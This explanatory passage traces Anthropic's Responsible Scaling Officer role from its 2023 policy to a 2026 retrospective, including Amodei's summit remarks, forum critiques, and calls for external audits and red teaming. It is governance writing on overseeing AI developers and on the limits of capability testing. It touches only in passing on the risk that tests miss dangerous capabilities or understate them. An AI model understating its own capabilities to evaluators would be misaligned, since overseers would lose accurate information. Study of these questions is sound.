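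### Amodei's remarks at the AI Safety Summit

Dario Amodei gave the officer more prominence at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. He offered three lessons to companies writing a similar policy: executives should be closely involved, the policy's rules should become requirements for product and research teams, and there should be accountability. On accountability, he said that the policy was a formal directive of the board, that Anthropic would introduce a whistleblower policy before reaching ASL-3, and that it already had an officer responsible for "ensuring compliance with the RSP" and "reporting to" the Trust.

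Amodei's remarks show that someone held the post within about six weeks of the policy taking effect, though he didn't name the person. The officer was useful to Anthropic's case because the whistleblower policy was still a plan, and the officer was the only part of the company's day-to-day accountability that Amodei could describe as already in place.

Amodei used the word "compliance", while version 1.0 makes the officer responsible for seeing that the commitments are "executed properly", which covers the quality of the work as well as obedience to the rules. A team that ran a weak test on time might comply with the schedule without executing the commitment properly. Amodei may have been using "compliance" as shorthand, since the audience had only a few minutes to take in the whole policy.

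The more important omission is the board. Under the policy, the officer reports to both the board and the Trust. Amodei mentioned only the Trust, which he described as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in Anthropic, and this made the arrangement sound more independent than it was. A listener could also have taken "reporting to" to mean that the trustees managed the officer, who was in fact an Anthropic employee required to send them a report. Amodei also called the board "ultimately" accountable to the Trust, which was then still years away from its planned majority.

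In the speech, Amodei presented the officer as a check on Anthropic rather than as a manager, although the role in version 1.0 has elements of both. He discussed the practical work separately, under the second lesson. Teams working on security, misuse, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (studying how models work internally) had needed to hire rapidly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Amodei wanted staff to expect that missing a deadline under the policy would affect Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products. Tracking those deadlines was part of the officer's job, but he did not link them to the role.

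Amodei acknowledged in the speech that stronger forms of accountability than an officer would be necessary as the risks grew. He said he hoped governments would turn the best parts of companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes.

### Readers who noticed the officer

A few days before the summit, the forum user Vaniver picked out two of Anthropic's commitments in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* as signs of "genuine organizational commitment rather than lip service". Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to make one person directly responsible for seeing that the company met its commitments, with a quarterly report on progress. Vaniver disclosed having a housemate and several friends at Anthropic, and a financial interest in its competitor OpenAI.

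Vaniver did not explain why these commitments were so convincing, but both have a disadvantage for the company making them. It cannot spend money set aside for a pause on other things, and if it makes one person responsible, it will find it harder to blame a failure on confusion between departments. The second disadvantage is smaller if outsiders don't know who the person is and cannot read the reports.

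Vaniver's main criticism was that testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Vaniver also thought that such capabilities might appear suddenly. No officer could solve this problem, since an officer could truthfully report that Anthropic had run every test on time and to a high standard even if the model had a dangerous capability that none of the tests was designed to find.

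The officer came up again in December 2023, when OpenAI published a trial version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, Stein-Perlman (2023) welcomed OpenAI's promise to keep its board informed and let it overrule the company's leadership. Stein-Perlman believed that no leading AI company had previously promised its board specific information, or any specific power beyond removing the chief executive. A reader quoted three of Anthropic's procedural commitments in reply, including the full item on the officer. Stein-Perlman apologised for forgetting them and corrected the post.

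The reader was right, but only partly because of the officer. Anthropic had also given its board the power to approve changes to the policy and promised to share evaluation results with the board. The exchange suggests these arrangements were easy to overlook, since Stein-Perlman knew Anthropic's policy well enough to recommend it as a comparison in the same post.

OpenAI was more precise than Anthropic about when its board would receive internal reports. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new policy, quotes OpenAI's promise that an internal advisory group would send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time. Anthropic made no such promise about the officer's reports, so its executives could see them before the board did.

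Another critic, commenting later on the forum version of Anthropic's announcement, suggested giving the Trust a liaison inside the company, ideally one employed by the Trust. The critic did not mention that the officer was already supposed to report to the trustees. The critic may have overlooked the officer, or may have thought an Anthropic employee who might answer to the chief executive was not independent enough.

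### What most of the debate was about

Most commentators were more interested in whether the policy would ever make Anthropic stop than in the officer's role. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that people who wanted a pause in AI development should specify what would have to happen before it could end, then press companies and governments to adopt that condition in their scaling policies. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, but the post does not mention the officer.

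One commenter replied that the actual commitments were much vaguer than Hubinger's argument required. The commenter said Anthropic had not worked out what to do about the most dangerous models and was, in effect, asking people to trust it to do so later. One of the commenter's main fears was that policymakers would get too favourable an impression. Mowshowitz, reviewing the policy after the summit, objected that training had to pause only if the required security was missing, so Anthropic could avoid a pause by putting that security in place, however alarming the model's abilities were.

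Mowshowitz did not mention the officer, but he argued that safety rules work only if the people making decisions really want to prevent a catastrophe and have the authority to do so. If he was right, a conscientious officer would not have helped much, because version 1.0 did not give the officer that authority. The officer's job was to carry out the policy as written, and where the policy allowed training to continue, the officer would have had no deficiency to report.

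Another dispute was over how to define an unacceptable level of risk. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argued that without clear risk thresholds, a company can change its standards as it goes and outsiders cannot hold it to account. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested borrowing figures from other industries. They cited a survey in which the highest acceptable probability of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year across various countries and industries.

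Anthropic's provisional threshold for ASL-4 appeared to be much looser. A model could reach that level if AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to match the risk from everything else. One estimate put that other risk at more than 1% per year for a biological attack on that scale, which is over 100 times the most permissive limit in the survey. They admitted that such small probabilities are hard to measure and offered their own figures tentatively.

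Clearer thresholds would have made the officer's work easier to judge. If a policy requires that risk not increase "substantially", an officer and a research team can disagree about whether a model has crossed the line without either being obviously wrong. They could still disagree under a numerical threshold, because someone would have to estimate the risk, but the board could see the estimate and ask how the team reached it.

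Some critics also objected to the name "responsible scaling policy", because it implies that companies can scale responsibly and will keep scaling. A commenter on Hubinger's post proposed "responsible training and deployment policy" instead. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, preferred OpenAI's term, "Preparedness Framework", because it conveys the need to prepare for catastrophic risks. The same objection applies to the officer's title, which refers to scaling even though the job might involve making sure that Anthropic stops scaling.

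### Calls for outside verification

The call for outside checks was more relevant to the officer, whose reports went only to the board and the Trust. Hubinger wanted companies to provide evidence that they would test their models effectively and not understate the models' capabilities, and suggested an external auditor as one way to do this. His recommendation applied to all AI companies and was not a criticism of Anthropic's officer, but it shows that even someone involved in drafting the policy saw a need for outside scrutiny.

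Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first trustees, praised much of the policy but thought that outsiders would need audits and red teaming before they could have confidence in Anthropic's security. He considered the board's approval of changes much better than nothing, but less good than effective independent oversight. As a trustee, he was among those due to receive the officer's reports, so he was calling for outside checks even though he would have access to information from inside the company.

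OpenAI went further than Anthropic by promising that qualified third parties would audit its evaluation results. Stein-Perlman's post still asked for a stronger commitment, perhaps including outside oversight of how OpenAI carried out its framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an insider, was responsible for overseeing how the company carried out its policy.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outside verification from ASL-3 onward but did not mention the officer, even though the post has almost the same purpose. They explained the need for outside checks with the example of aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and governments are supposed to inspect the manufacturers. They cited the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 to show what can happen when these layers fail. The officer would not have satisfied them, because in that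 system the officer would be closest to a manufacturer's own inspector.

An auditor could not do the officer's whole job, however. Auditors usually visit periodically and examine what has already happened, while an officer can notice in March that a safeguard due in June is running late. The officer could also tell an auditor where the weak points were, and the auditor could check what the officer had told the board against the records. Version 1.0 did not provide for this, because it gave no outside auditor access to the quarterly reports.

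A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested making safety experts personally accountable by having each company's safety leads write and sign its policy, so that readers would know they stood by the final version. Naming the officer in version 1.0 would have made that person similarly accountable for how Anthropic carried out the policy. Outsiders could then have asked the officer about missed commitments, even if they couldn't see the reports.

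### The role in a 2026 retrospective

Williams and Freund briefly mentioned the Responsible Scaling Officer in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They cited the officer's appointment as an example of the first policy's procedural commitments. They also noted that the post remained in version 3.0, and described the officer as overseeing compliance, much as Amodei had in 2023.

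Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own. The officer role spread much less widely, and a 2025 assessment of 12 companies found it only at Anthropic. Other companies may have preferred to give the work to committees or existing executives. Anthropic also rarely mentioned the officer when it promoted the policy, which may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

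Williams and Freund's main concern about oversight was similar to the one commentators had raised in 2023. Anthropic still set its own safety goals, judged its own progress and decided what to leave out of its public reports, and its Risk Reports required independent review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them. They also suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deployed models above a certain level of capability, so that directors would decide on deployment as well as read reports.
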